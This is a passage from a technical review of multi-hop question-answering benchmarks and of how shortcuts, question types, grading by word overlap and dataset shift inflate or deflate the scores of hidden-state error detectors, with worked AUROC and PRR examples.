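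These are HotpotQA's *bridge questions*. For its *comparison questions*, the team made 42 lists of similar things, such as the highest mountains on Earth, and gave workers two items from the same list. Some comparison questions have yes-or-no answers so that answering them requires both articles. "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?" needs only the article on Iron Maiden, whereas asking whether the two bands come from the same country needs both. *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA* (2023) reports that 80% of all the questions are bridge questions and 20% are comparison questions.

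The word "bridge" describes how workers wrote a question, but a model may not have to answer it the same way. For example, one question asks which former Pittsburgh Pirate was nicknamed "The Cobra". The workers had one paragraph that listed former Pirates and another about Dave Parker, but anyone who knows Parker's nickname can answer without the list. Yang and colleagues classified 15% of their hand-sorted test questions as this type, in which the reader checks several properties of one answer.

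Workers also marked the sentences they had used, which are called *supporting facts*. Researchers can use these labels to check whether a model attends to the right sentences. The labels don't include sub-questions or intermediate answers, so they can't show which hop a model got wrong.

HotpotQA has two official settings. In the standard *distractor setting*, the model receives ten paragraphs, eight of them irrelevant. In the *full-wiki setting*, it has to search the first paragraphs of more than five million Wikipedia articles. The table shows how often Yang's 2018 baseline model matched the reference answer exactly.

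| Setting | Bridge questions | Comparison questions |
|---|---|---|
| Distractor | 43% | 49% |
| Full wiki | 20% | 44% |

Search hurts performance on bridge questions much more than on comparison questions because a comparison question usually names both things to look up, while a bridge question leaves one out.

The development and test questions in HotpotQA were also selected for difficulty. Yang and colleagues first put 18,089 questions, mostly single-hop, into the training set because they came from workers who tended to write easy ones. They then ran their 2018 baseline model on the rest and added the 60% it answered correctly and with confidence to the training set. The development and test sets come only from the questions that remained. As a result, a fifth of the training questions come from the mostly single-hop group, and another 63% are ones the baseline could answer. Two papers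 that report results on HotpotQA may have used quite different questions if one sampled from the training set and the other from the development set.

### When one paragraph is enough

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a model that couldn't combine paragraphs. It read each of the ten paragraphs separately, proposed an answer from each and kept the one from the paragraph that seemed most likely to contain an answer. They scored it by F1, which gives partial credit for shared words:

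F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

On a scale of 0 to 100, the single-paragraph model scored 67.1 in the distractor setting. The best listed system, which could use all the paragraphs, scored 69.8. In the full-wiki setting, the single-paragraph model scored about 38.

People could also answer many bridge questions without seeing both of the paragraphs each question was written for. On 200 of these questions, graduate students scored 87.4 with all ten paragraphs, and another group scored 82.1 with one of those two paragraphs missing.

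To find out why, Min and colleagues went through 100 bridge questions by hand, together with their paragraphs.

| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Needs multi-hop reasoning | 27% | The city of the university where Ralph Hefferline taught psychology. The paragraphs mention several universities. |
| Weak distractors | 35% | The government post of the actress who played Corliss Archer in a film. Only one actress in the paragraphs held such a post. |
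| Redundant evidence | 26% | The founder of Kaiser Ventures, whom the question also describes as a shipbuilder. The company has only one founder. |
| Single-hop | 8% | The release date of an album by the band Poison. One sentence contains everything. |

The other 4% had wrong or ambiguous reference answers. With only 100 questions, each of the larger shares could be off by about nine percentage points.

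Comparison questions were harder to answer from a single paragraph. Rules based on their wording classified 45% as needing both paragraphs, 36% as possibly needing both and 17% as single-hop. On the first two groups, the single-paragraph model did about as well as guessing between two options.

These shares do not carry over to closed-book tests. Weak distractors are a flaw in the passages, so they can only help a model that is given passages. A closed-book model can't search the passages for the only actress with a government post. It has to recall that Shirley Temple played Corliss Archer and then recall her post. Redundant evidence also helps a closed-book model because the redundancy is in the question, so a model that knows who founded Kaiser Ventures needs one fact in either setting. Up to 62% of the sampled bridge questions might therefore need two facts in a closed-book test, instead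 of 27%. The true figure is probably lower, since models can use other shortcuts, such as a learned link from the starting entity straight to the answer.

Orgad's team found that probe scores fell when HotpotQA questions came with their passages. If Min's sample is typical, most bridge questions in that setting can be solved from one paragraph, so many of the errors may not involve a reasoning chain. The lower score is therefore weak evidence that broken chains are hard to detect.

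Better distractors are hard to find. Min and colleagues replaced the eight irrelevant paragraphs with ones that their model wrongly identified as the source of the answer, and the model's F1 fell from 67.1 to 46.8. After they retrained it on distractors of this kind, its F1 recovered to 60.1.

### Benchmarks with known sub-questions

*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) explains why a model can score higher by taking shortcuts on multi-hop questions. The chance of getting every hop right shrinks as the chain grows, but the chance of answering the last hop while ignoring the earlier ones stays the same. If a model gets a four-hop chain right 66% of the time, a shortcut that works 70% of the time is the better strategy. In a good multi-hop dataset, the shortcut has to succeed less often than the full chain.

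They built MuSiQue from the bottom up, out of single-hop questions in five existing datasets. Two questions can form a pair if the answer to the first appears in the second:

1. Who was the first President of Namibia? Sam Nujoma.
2. Who succeeded Sam Nujoma? Hifikepunye Pohamba.

The team filtered such pairs in two ways. They dropped a first question if a trained model could answer it without its paragraph. They also deleted the bridge entity from the second question, leaving "Who succeeded ___?", and dropped the question if a model could still find the answer among ten paragraphs. Only 26.5% of the second questions survived. Crowd workers then turned the remaining pairs into single questions, such as "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?", and longer chains into questions with three or four hops.

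Two further steps prevent other shortcuts. The training questions share no single-hop question, answer or supporting paragraph with the test questions, so a model can't reuse memorised facts. The irrelevant paragraphs are supporting paragraphs from other MuSiQue questions, which makes them hard to recognise as irrelevant.

Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, built 2WikiMultihopQA differently, generating 192,606 questions from templates and Wikidata facts stored as triples. For example, (La La Land, distributor, Summit Entertainment) and (Summit Entertainment, founded by, Bernd Eichinger) give a question about who founded the company that distributed *La La Land*. Other questions use kinship rules, such as that a father's father is a grandfather, to ask about someone's grandfather without mentioning the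 father. A third kind compares two things through a bridge entity for each, such as asking which of two films has the older director.

For a bridge question, their checks require the first paragraph to mention the bridge entity but not the answer. The irrelevant paragraphs describe the same types of thing as the relevant ones, so a model can't find the answer by, for example, looking for the only actress. The templates also exclude the kinds of comparison questions that Min's team had found solvable with one hop.

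Trivedi and colleagues trained deliberately limited models on all three datasets. The table shows their F1.

| What the model can read | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question and one paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| All paragraphs, but not the question | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
| Only the question | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |

MuSiQue is much harder to answer by shortcut, though a model using one still scores 32.0. On 2WikiMultihopQA, a model that never saw the question got half the credit, which suggests that the templates leave strong patterns in the paragraphs. Ho et al.'s own single-hop model solved about 80% of the questions they generated. They moved the solved questions into the training set and split the rest between training, development and testing.

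MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA are useful for error detection mainly because they break each question into steps, so a researcher can ask a model for each fact separately. MuSiQue supplies the sub-questions and their answers, and each triple in 2WikiMultihopQA is easily turned into a sub-question. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a study of how models can train on combined questions, measures accuracy in a similar way, scoring 512 of MuSiQue's single-hop steps alongside the two-, three- and four-hop questions.

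MuSiQue is less suitable for closed-book tests. Its filter removes first-hop questions that a model could answer from memory, so the remaining facts are probably more obscure. That may be one reason a 4-billion-parameter model got only about 6% of the four-hop questions right in the LoRU study.

### What the question type gives away

HotpotQA's two question types, like question difficulty, can raise a detector's score even if the detector ignores the answers. Suppose a test has equal numbers of bridge and comparison questions, and the model gets 70% of the bridge questions and 30% of the comparison questions wrong. A detector could then do better than chance by giving every bridge question the same high risk score and every comparison question the same low one.

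The model correctly answers 30 of 100 bridge questions and 70 of 100 comparison questions. That gives 100 right and 100 wrong answers in total, which form 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs of one wrong and one right answer.

| Wrong answer from | Right answer from | Pairs | Credit per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | Comparison | 70 × 70 = 4,900 | 1 |
| Bridge | Bridge | 70 × 30 = 2,100 | ½ |
| Comparison | Comparison | 30 × 70 = 2,100 | ½ |
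| Comparison | Bridge | 30 × 30 = 900 | 0 |

AUROC = (4,900 + 1,050 + 1,050) / 10,000 = 0.70

A probe can easily learn this rule, since the first few words of a question often reveal its type. If the detector also had an AUROC of 0.60 within each type, the two middle rows would contribute 0.60 per pair and the total would rise to 0.74, which on its own would make the detector look much better than it is.

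The size of the effect depends on the model. Given the exact-match scores for Yang's baseline and the 80/20 mix, question type alone would give an AUROC of 0.52 in the distractor setting and 0.60 in the full-wiki setting. Studies of current models rarely report error rates by question type, so readers usually can't calculate the effect from the published scores.

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, list HotpotQA and HaluEval among the datasets with this bias. They describe a similar shortcut by subject. If a model is good at science and bad at history, a detector can do well by recognising history questions. Their remedy is to estimate how well a predictor would do from the question alone and subtract that:

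contribution of the model's own state ≈ full score − score from the question alone

In the example, subtraction gives 0.74 − 0.70 = 0.04, although the detector is 0.10 above chance within each question type. Subtraction shows a problem with the 0.74, but reporting AUROC separately for bridge and comparison questions is simpler and more informative.

### Guesses, memorised answers and aliases

Answers that a model can guess have the opposite effect and can make a good detector look worse. Suppose a model knows the answer to half of 100 two-option questions and guesses the rest. It gets 50 right from knowledge, 25 right by luck and 25 wrong. A detector that recognises every guess gives all 50 guesses the same high score. It ranks the wrong answers above the 50 known ones but ties them with the 25 lucky ones:

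AUROC = (50 × 1 + 25 × ½) / 75 = 0.83

A detector that relies on signals of ignorance can't distinguish lucky guesses from unlucky ones, because both come from the same state of knowledge. This limits its score on yes-or-no questions, where guesses are often right. The same detector would score close to 1.0 on open-ended questions, where guesses almost always fail. Yes-or-no answers make up 6% of a HotpotQA sample but 31% of 2WikiMultihopQA, so the highest score the detector can reach differs between the two datasets.

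Memorised questions are another problem. HotpotQA has been public since 2018, and a model whose training text included a question with its answer can recall the pair as a single fact. The answer would then be right and confident but reveal nothing about how the model connects two hops. Reusing facts across questions can also raise scores. MuSiQue reports that the F1 of a single-paragraph model trained for the study rose from 32.0 to 85.1 when the data were split at random, so that training and test questions could share facts. A probe trained on some HotpotQA questions and tested on others might benefit in a similar way if the same people and places recur, though the detector studies don't measure this.

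String matching also marks some correct answers as wrong. Ho and colleagues accept only one name per person or thing, and they suspect this lowered human scores for listing the underlying facts. MuSiQue includes lists of accepted aliases. Seo and colleagues point to questions with several true answers, such as Daniel Bernoulli's field, for which one dataset accepts only "physics".

Such mistakes in the labels lower a detector's measured score more as models improve. Suppose the detector is perfect, but the grader wrongly rejects 10% of the right answers. If 50 of 100 answers are really wrong, the grader counts 55 as wrong, and the detector can't separate the 5 mislabeled answers from the other right ones. Its AUROC is (50 + 2.5) / 55 = 0.95. If only 20 are really wrong, the grader counts 28 as wrong, and the AUROC drops to (20 + 4) / 28 = 0.86.

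### Labels based on word overlap

Many studies grade by word overlap instead of exact matching. A common measure, ROUGE-L, is an F1 score that counts only shared words in the same order. Researchers often label an answer correct if it scores at least 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1. With "Sacramento Kings" as the reference, this can fail in both directions:

- "Buddy Hield was the MVP, and he plays for the Sacramento Kings" has 12 words, 2 of them shared. Its score is 4/14 = 0.29, so the grader marks a correct answer as wrong.
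- "Los Angeles Kings" has 3 words, 1 of them shared. Its score is 2/5 = 0.40, so the grader marks a wrong answer as correct.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested how much this distorts comparisons between detectors. It graded the same answers twice, once with ROUGE-L and once with GPT-4o-mini as a judge, then calculated each detector's AUROC against both sets of labels. The table shows results for Mistral-7B-Instruct on NQ-Open, an open-domain version of Natural Questions. Eigenscore, eRank and LogDet summarise the model's internal representations.

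| Detector | AUROC, word overlap | AUROC, judge |
|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 |

Semantic entropy moves from fourth place to first, and perplexity from third to fifth. The paper reports a 45.9% drop for perplexity, but that figure comes from dividing by the lower score. Relative to the original 0.852, the drop is 31%. Word-overlap labels don't always inflate a detector's score. With Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, perplexity scored 0.733 against the overlap labels and 0.789 against the judge's.

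The judge labels answers more accurately than ROUGE-L does. On 200 answers that three people also graded, its labels had an F1 of 0.83 against the human labels, compared with 0.57 for ROUGE-L. The sample was chosen to include many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so the gap would be smaller on ordinary answers.

Length explains much of the distortion. ROUGE-L penalises long answers, so a detector that responds to length will agree with its labels. Eigenscore's correlation with answer length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. But length is also a real clue, because wrong answers tended to be longer even by the judge's labels. Any detector should therefore at least beat average answer length as a baseline. In a test where the prompt included five example answers, the average length of ten sampled answers scored 0.71 for Mistral, against 0.73 for semantic entropy and 0.69 for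 Eigenscore.

The study didn't include HotpotQA. Overlap grading could do more harm there, because a model that names the bridge entity before answering writes a longer response, as in the Hield example. Orgad's team checked whether the reference answer appeared anywhere before a wrong alternative, which avoids the length penalty but still misses aliases.

### HaluEval's supplied false answers

Several detector studies use HaluEval as their multi-hop test. To build its question-answering part, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) took 10,000 questions from HotpotQA's training set. They gave ChatGPT each question with its right answer and the relevant text, and told it to write a plausible false answer. ChatGPT did this in two ways and then picked the more convincing result. For example, one question asks for the political party of the man who opened the Royal Spa Centre in 1972. The right answer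 is "Conservative", and ChatGPT's false one is "Labour Party".

HaluEval's questions are a random sample of HotpotQA's training set, so about a fifth should come from the mostly single-hop group that Yang's team set aside. They are therefore probably easier to answer without combining facts than the questions in HotpotQA's test set.

Researchers use the dataset in two very different ways. Some show a model the supplied right and false answers and test whether a detector can tell them apart. Others give the model only the questions and test the detector on the model's own errors. The attention studies by Binkowski's team took the second approach, and so does *CHORD* (2026), which uses the supplied false answer only for grading.

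The supplied false answers are easy to spot by their length. Li and colleagues asked for false answers at most about five words longer than the right ones, but most right answers are very short. According to *Chainpoll* (2023), the false answers average 66 characters and the right ones 14. About 90% of the right answers have fewer than 25 characters, compared with 5% of the false ones. Flagging every answer of 25 characters or more would therefore catch 95% of the false answers and wrongly flag about 10% of the right ones, which gives an AUROC of about 0.93. A hidden-state probe with a similar score may have learned only to detect length.

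Even if the difference in length were removed, a model reading ChatGPT's false answer would be processing text it might never have produced, and its internal signals may reflect how unexpected the text is. When a model makes its own mistake, it writes an answer that it found likely. Confident errors, the hardest kind to detect, could therefore be almost absent from the supplied answers. The instructions also don't call for answers that get the bridge entity wrong but the second step right, such as naming Michael Jackson's mother when the song is by Stevie Wonder.

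For *Osiris*, Shan, Bauer and Manning (2025) made a similar dataset from MuSiQue by having GPT-4o write false answers. Some are subtle. For a question about which orchestra worked with the band behind "Creeping Death", the false answer is the Berlin Philharmonic, which appears in the passages but worked with a different band. They used the data to train a 7-billion-parameter model to flag errors by reading answers, without using internal signals. It caught 94% of the real errors in RAGTruth, up from 66% before training. But only 37% of its flags were correct, down from 40%, which means much of the gain came from flagging more answers.

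### A fair test

TriviaQA and HotpotQA differ in much more than the number of hops. A better comparison would hold as much else constant as possible.

*NOVELHOPQA* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 questions written by GPT-4o for each number of hops from one to four, all based on the same 83 novels. With 64,000 tokens of a novel in the prompt, the average accuracy of seven models fell from 86% on one-hop questions to 74% on four-hop ones. When the prompt contained only the paragraphs that each question was based on, accuracy fell from 94.2% to 93.2%. Most of the extra difficulty therefore came from finding the facts in a long text, not from combining them. The study did not test error detectors, but a detector's score could also reflect how hard the facts were to find rather than how hard they were to combine.

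The benchmark doesn't provide a separate question for each hop, so it can't show which fact a model lacked. MuSiQue's two-hop questions can. A fair test could work as follows:

1. Choose two-hop questions with known sub-questions and leave out those with only two possible answers. Check that both facts are necessary. *DEMYSTIFYING DEEP SEARCH* (2025), a benchmark for search agents, has a strict version of this check. A strong model must fail without the evidence, succeed with all of it and fail again when any one piece is missing.
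2. Ask the model each sub-question on its own, several times, and then the full question. If it names the wrong bridge entity, ask the second sub-question about that entity too.
3. Grade every answer with a judge that knows the accepted aliases, and have people check a sample.
4. Sort the full questions by what the model knew, and calculate a separate AUROC for each type of failure against the same set of right answers.

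The table shows how the sorting would work for the mother of the singer of "Superstition".

| Who sang it? | Who is Stevie Wonder's mother? | Answer to the full question | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stevie Wonder | Lula | Katherine | Knew both facts but failed to connect them |
| Michael Jackson | Lula | Katherine | Wrong bridge entity, sound second step |
| Stevie Wonder | Doesn't know | Any wrong name | Second fact missing |
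| Michael Jackson | Lula | Lula | Right answer, probably by a shortcut |

The extra question in step 2 identifies the second row. If the model also answers "Katherine" when asked for Jackson's mother, its second step was probably sound. This sorting is imperfect because a model may recall a fact when asked directly but not inside a longer question.

The sub-questions also provide a single-fact comparison for the multi-hop questions. "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" and "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" have the same answer and involve the same relation, so the main difference is the extra hop. Researchers could train the same detector on equal numbers of both types and report its scores next to those of two baselines, one using only the question and one using only the answer's length.

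The main obstacle is the small number of errors. With 100 errors of one type and 400 right answers, an AUROC of 0.75 has a margin of error of about 0.06, more than the largest gap Orgad's team found between their probes' scores on TriviaQA and closed-book HotpotQA. MuSiQue's development set has 1,252 two-hop questions, but a model that rarely knows the facts would leave few right answers to compare the errors against.

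None of the detector comparisons described so far sorts errors this way. If a wrong bridge entity makes an error harder to detect, the detector's AUROC in the second row should be clearly lower than in the third, and lower than on single-fact questions about the same people. If the scores are about equal, something other than the extra hop makes multi-hop errors hard to detect.

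## Whether a detector trained on one kind of question works on another

Labelled answers are easier to collect for trivia than for multi-hop questions, so it would be convenient to train a probe on TriviaQA and use it on HotpotQA. Researchers use the term *transfer* for applying a detector to a dataset or task it was not trained on.

Successful transfer wouldn't prove that the probe detects broken chains. For example, a probe trained on TriviaQA may have learned to recognise questions about obscure people. If so, it would also flag HotpotQA questions about obscure people, and could score well without detecting a wrong bridge entity.

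### From one dataset to another

Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each of their ten datasets and tested it on the others. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, most pairs scored above 0.5, which looks like widespread transfer. But the scoring rule made this almost certain:

transfer score = max(AUROC, 1 − AUROC)

The transfer score treats a reversed ranking as if it were correct, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.3 scores 0.7, and no pair of training and test datasets can score below 0.5. The team also used the layer and token that worked best on each test dataset. Without labels for the new questions, a user couldn't choose the layer and token this way or know that a ranking needed reversing.

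The team then subtracted the score of a baseline that needs no training, the lowest logit (the model's score for a token before softmax) within the exact answer. The transferred probes rarely scored higher than this baseline. An equal score doesn't prove that the probe and the logits use the same information, but it removes the practical reason for using the probe.

Some transfer remained between datasets that require similar skills. One such group contains TriviaQA, closed-book HotpotQA and Movies, a set of questions about who played a given character in a given film. Another contains three tests of common-sense reasoning. The paper's text doesn't give separate figures for transfer from TriviaQA to HotpotQA, the reverse direction, or HotpotQA with passages.

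A transferred probe is unlikely to beat one trained on the test dataset itself, so the most it can add is roughly the gap between that probe and the baseline. The table gives this gap in AUROC, based on the team's other results.

| Model | TriviaQA | HotpotQA, closed-book | HotpotQA, with passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
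| Llama-3-8B | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.11 |

On closed-book HotpotQA, a probe trained on TriviaQA could therefore add about 0.07 to 0.12 over the lowest logit. This range overstates the gain for the two base models, because the lowest token probability is a stronger baseline for them. Against that baseline, the gap for Mistral-7B is only 0.02.

HotpotQA with passages is not in the group where transfer still worked. That makes sense if transfer elsewhere depends on cues about what the model remembers, since those cues are less useful when the passages supply the facts.

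### Five degrees of shift

In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes to measure how quickly performance falls as the training data become less like the test data. Their framework, ProbeDrift, keeps the number of training examples at 1,800 and changes only their source. Its short-answer test sets are TriviaQA, SciQ (science questions) and CoQA (conversational questions).

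ProbeDrift measures detectors by their *prediction–rejection ratio* (PRR). The idea is to discard the riskiest answers one by one and track the average correctness of those that remain. The area under that curve is then compared with the areas for random discarding and for a perfect ranking:

PRR = (area for the detector − area for random) / (area for perfect − area for random)

Suppose a model gives two right and two wrong answers, and a detector ranks them, from riskiest to safest, as wrong, right, wrong, right. Discarding the answers one at a time in that order changes the share of right answers among those left from 1/2 to 2/3, 1/2 and 1, an average of 0.667. A perfect detector would discard both wrong answers first and average 0.792, while random discarding would average 0.5. The PRR is the detector's gain over random discarding divided by the perfect detector's gain, or 0.167 / 0.292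 = 0.57. The same ranking has an AUROC of 0.75, so the two measures are not interchangeable. A PRR of 0 means the detector does no better than guessing, and a negative PRR means it does worse.

The table shows the average PRR on the short-answer sets. The probes are versions of SAPLMA, the small neural network trained on hidden states. Sequence probability, the model's probability for its whole answer, needs no training, so its score is the same in every row.

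| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B, middle layer | Llama-3.1-8B, last layer | Llama-3.1-8B, sequence probability | Gemma-2-9B, middle layer | Gemma-2-9B, sequence probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Several other datasets, mixed tasks | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
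| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.64 |

The middle-layer probe beat sequence probability only with Llama, and only when it was trained on the test dataset. Its average results were worst when it was trained on one other question-answering dataset, as it would be if a TriviaQA probe were used on HotpotQA. Results in this setting varied widely between datasets. With Llama, the PRR was 0.46 on TriviaQA, 0.27 on SciQ and 0.03 on CoQA, where the questions are about a supplied text.

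Most of these figures come from a single training run and may slightly overstate the probe's performance. When Stacey and colleagues repeated two of the Llama settings five times on a smaller group of datasets, the averages fell from 0.36 to 0.31 and from 0.30 to 0.22.

Linear probes still work when trained and tested on the same dataset, so the hidden states still contain evidence of errors. When a probe fails on a new dataset, the likelier reason is that right and wrong answers differ along another direction there. For example, if right answers have a larger first entry in their hidden-state vectors in one dataset and a larger second entry in another, a probe trained on the first dataset will use the wrong entry on the second.

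Some design choices have little effect when a detector is trained and tested on the same dataset, but a large effect when it is trained on a different task. Averaging the hidden states of all the answer's tokens gave a PRR of 0.58 with training on the same dataset and 0.25 with training on a different task. Using only the last token gave 0.57 and 0.09. The comparison didn't include the exact answer tokens that Orgad's team recommends, so it is unclear how well they work when the task changes.

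On longer answers, such as summaries and replies to biomedical questions, the middle-layer Llama probe's score fell from 0.32 to between 0.03 and 0.12. Sequence probability scored −0.01, so it was not a useful substitute.

### Nineteen features compared

*From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares 19 features as inputs to a linear probe. It uses seven datasets, grouped by answer format into three "tasks": short answer, yes-or-no and multiple choice. The table gives AUROC for six of the features. The first column of scores is an average over five models, while the transfer scores are for Qwen3-8B.

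| Feature | Same dataset | Another dataset, same task | Another task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, averaged over tokens and layers | 0.828 | 0.797 | 0.640 |
| Hidden state, last token and layer | 0.819 | 0.792 | 0.603 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.824 | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Attention to recent tokens | 0.812 | 0.774 | 0.530 |
| Internal variance | 0.756 | 0.760 | 0.746 |
| Average highest token probability | 0.572 | 0.585 | 0.571 |

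Simple readings of hidden states and attention did best on familiar data, but lost most of their advantage when the answer format changed. Internal variance started lower and hardly fell. It consists of just three numbers: the entropy of the output and two measures of how much the layers differ from one another. One of these is the circular variance:

circular variance = 1 − length of the average of h(l) / ‖h(l)‖ over all layers l

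Here h(l) is the answer's average hidden state at layer l, and dividing h(l) by its length leaves only its direction. If h(l) points the same way at every layer, the circular variance is 0. If there are two layers, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the average is (0.5, 0.5), which has a length of 0.71, so the circular variance is 0.29.

A probe with three inputs can memorise little that is specific to one dataset, which may be why it transfers better. But having few inputs does not guarantee good transfer. Probes that used only one of the two layer measures sometimes ranked the same answers in nearly opposite orders, depending on which dataset they were trained on. The ranking of the features also changed substantially when Srey and colleagues repeated the transfer test with Gemma-3-12B.

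The two 2026 studies have conflicting results on which type of probe works better. Stacey and colleagues found that linear probes can be much less robust than small neural networks, depending on how they are trained, while Srey and colleagues found that more flexible probes generally transferred worse.

### Why the lookback ratio looks strong in one study and weak in the other

The lookback ratio compares attention to the context with attention to generated text. In the factorised study, it ranked second of 19 features on familiar data. In ProbeDrift, with Llama and short answers, its PRR on familiar data was 0.27, the lowest of any method, and it scored 0.00 after training on several other datasets.

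Part of the contrast comes from scale, since guessing scores 0.5 on one measure and 0 on the other, but scale can't explain the difference in rank. The studies also used different models, mostly different datasets, and different ways of labelling answers. Srey and colleagues had a language model mark short answers right or wrong, while Stacey and colleagues used AlignScore, an automatic measure of factual consistency. AlignScore gives each answer a continuous score, so they replaced the detector's usual logistic regression with linear regression. Neither study tested which of these differences matters most. In both studies, the lookback ratio transferred poorly to a different task.

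Probability shows the opposite pattern. It works well in ProbeDrift and poorly in the factorised study, and much of the difference may come from how each study calculates it. The factorised study averages the highest token probability at each position, which can almost hide a single doubtful name. If nine tokens in an answer have probability 1 and the tenth has 0.4, the average is 0.94, while the probability of the whole sequence is 0.4.

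### Prompts and labels

Srey and colleagues also tested whether asking for written reasoning changes how well probes work. They compared direct answers, one sentence of reasoning and full step-by-step reasoning on two multiple-choice datasets. Probes generally did worst with one sentence of reasoning, although the models' accuracy didn't fall. With full reasoning, the probes recovered some of the loss and occasionally did better than with direct answers.

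One possible reason is that most features are averages over the whole response, so the reasoning dilutes the signal from the answer. The team tested this on StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require several unstated steps, by averaging only over the answer's tokens. This improved some hidden-state features but made several probability-based ones much worse, so dilution is at most part of the explanation. On a set of mathematics problems, by contrast, reasoning improved both Gemma's accuracy and the probes.

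Probes also scored higher on three short-answer datasets when their training labels came from a language model's judgements rather than from word overlap or AlignScore. On SciQ, the language model's labels agreed with a person's on 94% of answers, compared with 60% for AlignScore and 55% for ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap.

The 60% does not necessarily undermine ProbeDrift, which uses AlignScore and includes SciQ. Srey and colleagues turned AlignScore into right-or-wrong labels with a cut-off of 0.5, and a score can rank answers well even if that cut-off is badly placed. In ProbeDrift's own small human check, AlignScore ranked pairs of SciQ answers about as well as a language-model judge did. Scoring ProbeDrift's Llama probe with a judge made its decline on short answers smaller, but the PRR still fell from 0.68 to between 0.31 and 0.55.

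### What this means for multi-hop questions

Neither 2026 study includes HotpotQA among its main test sets, so they provide only indirect evidence about multi-hop questions. TriviaQA and HotpotQA questions both mostly have short answers, so the factorised study's "same task" column is the closer comparison. Its hidden-state probes lost little performance in that column. ProbeDrift's results for a single dataset from the same task are far less encouraging. Neither result includes the effect of an extra hop.

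StrategyQA is only a partial substitute. A question such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" requires two facts, when Aristotle lived and when laptops appeared. But a model can guess the yes-or-no answer correctly half the time, and there is often no bridge entity to get wrong. Moving a probe from TriviaQA to StrategyQA changes both the number of facts required and the answer format. The only other yes-or-no dataset in the study is BoolQ, which supplies a passage with each question.

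### Training on many datasets

The case for a detector that works everywhere is stronger when its training data are varied. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, looked for one direction in a model's hidden states that separates true from false answers across tasks. (This is a different team from the one that studied the order in which entities appear across layers.) Their simplest method subtracts the average state for wrong answers from the average for right ones:

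θ = average h for right answers − average h for wrong answers

The probe marks an answer correct if θ · h is at least 0. The points where θ · h = 0 form a flat boundary, the hyperplane of the title.

A more conventional linear probe trained only on TruthfulQA classified 82% of that dataset's test answers correctly but averaged 54% on eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%. When trained on 41 datasets from 14 tasks, the averaging method reached 70% with LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on the same eight datasets, which belong to three other tasks. Asking the model whether the answer was correct gave 65%. The variety of training datasets mattered more than the number of examples from each, as ten per dataset worked about as well as 800.

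On factual questions, the probe's advantage over self-evaluation was smaller, with averages of 71% and 69% right across Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SciQ. With Mistral-7B, the gap was wider, at 76% to 69%. The training data included versions of Natural Questions and TriviaQA with the answers rewritten as full sentences, so those two test sets were not entirely new to the probe.

The study provides little evidence on whether a detector trained on single-fact questions works on multi-hop ones, because HotpotQA and StrategyQA, which are both multi-hop, were in the training pool and not among the test sets. GPT-4 wrote the false HotpotQA answers, so the probe learned from supplied text instead of mistakes made by the model being probed. HaluEval has the same weakness.

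ProbeDrift also found that more varied training data helped. With the same number of examples, Llama's middle-layer probe reached a PRR of 0.46 when trained on several other datasets, compared with 0.26 when trained on one dataset from the same task. Both scores are below the 0.57 of sequence probability.

Srey and colleagues found a similar limit when they trained probes on all seven of their datasets and tested them on individual claims in longer texts about books, cities and other subjects. The best of these probes averaged an AUROC of 0.69 for Qwen3-8B, 0.61 for Gemma and 0.66 for Llama, about the same as the best methods that needed no training (0.68, 0.63 and 0.66).

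### Falling back on sequence probability

If a probe is better on familiar answers and sequence probability is better on unfamiliar ones, a detector could switch between them. The Hybrid Back-Off method of Stacey and colleagues measures how far an answer's hidden state lies from the training data, using a distance that counts a deviation as larger in directions where the training data vary little. R is the answer's rank by this distance among the training answers, from near 0 for the closest to near 1 for the furthest:

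weight of sequence probability = R + 0.5 if R ≤ 0.5, otherwise 1

The probe gets the remaining weight, so at R = 0.2, for example, sequence probability counts for 0.7 and the probe for 0.3. Any answer further out than half the training answers is scored by sequence probability alone.

With Llama and short answers, the method reached a PRR of 0.66 on familiar data and 0.61 after training on several other datasets. In both cases it beat the probe and sequence probability used separately. In the other three settings it scored 0.57, the same as sequence probability, so its robustness there comes from ignoring the probe. On long answers from familiar data, it scored 0.20, compared with 0.32 for the probe alone.

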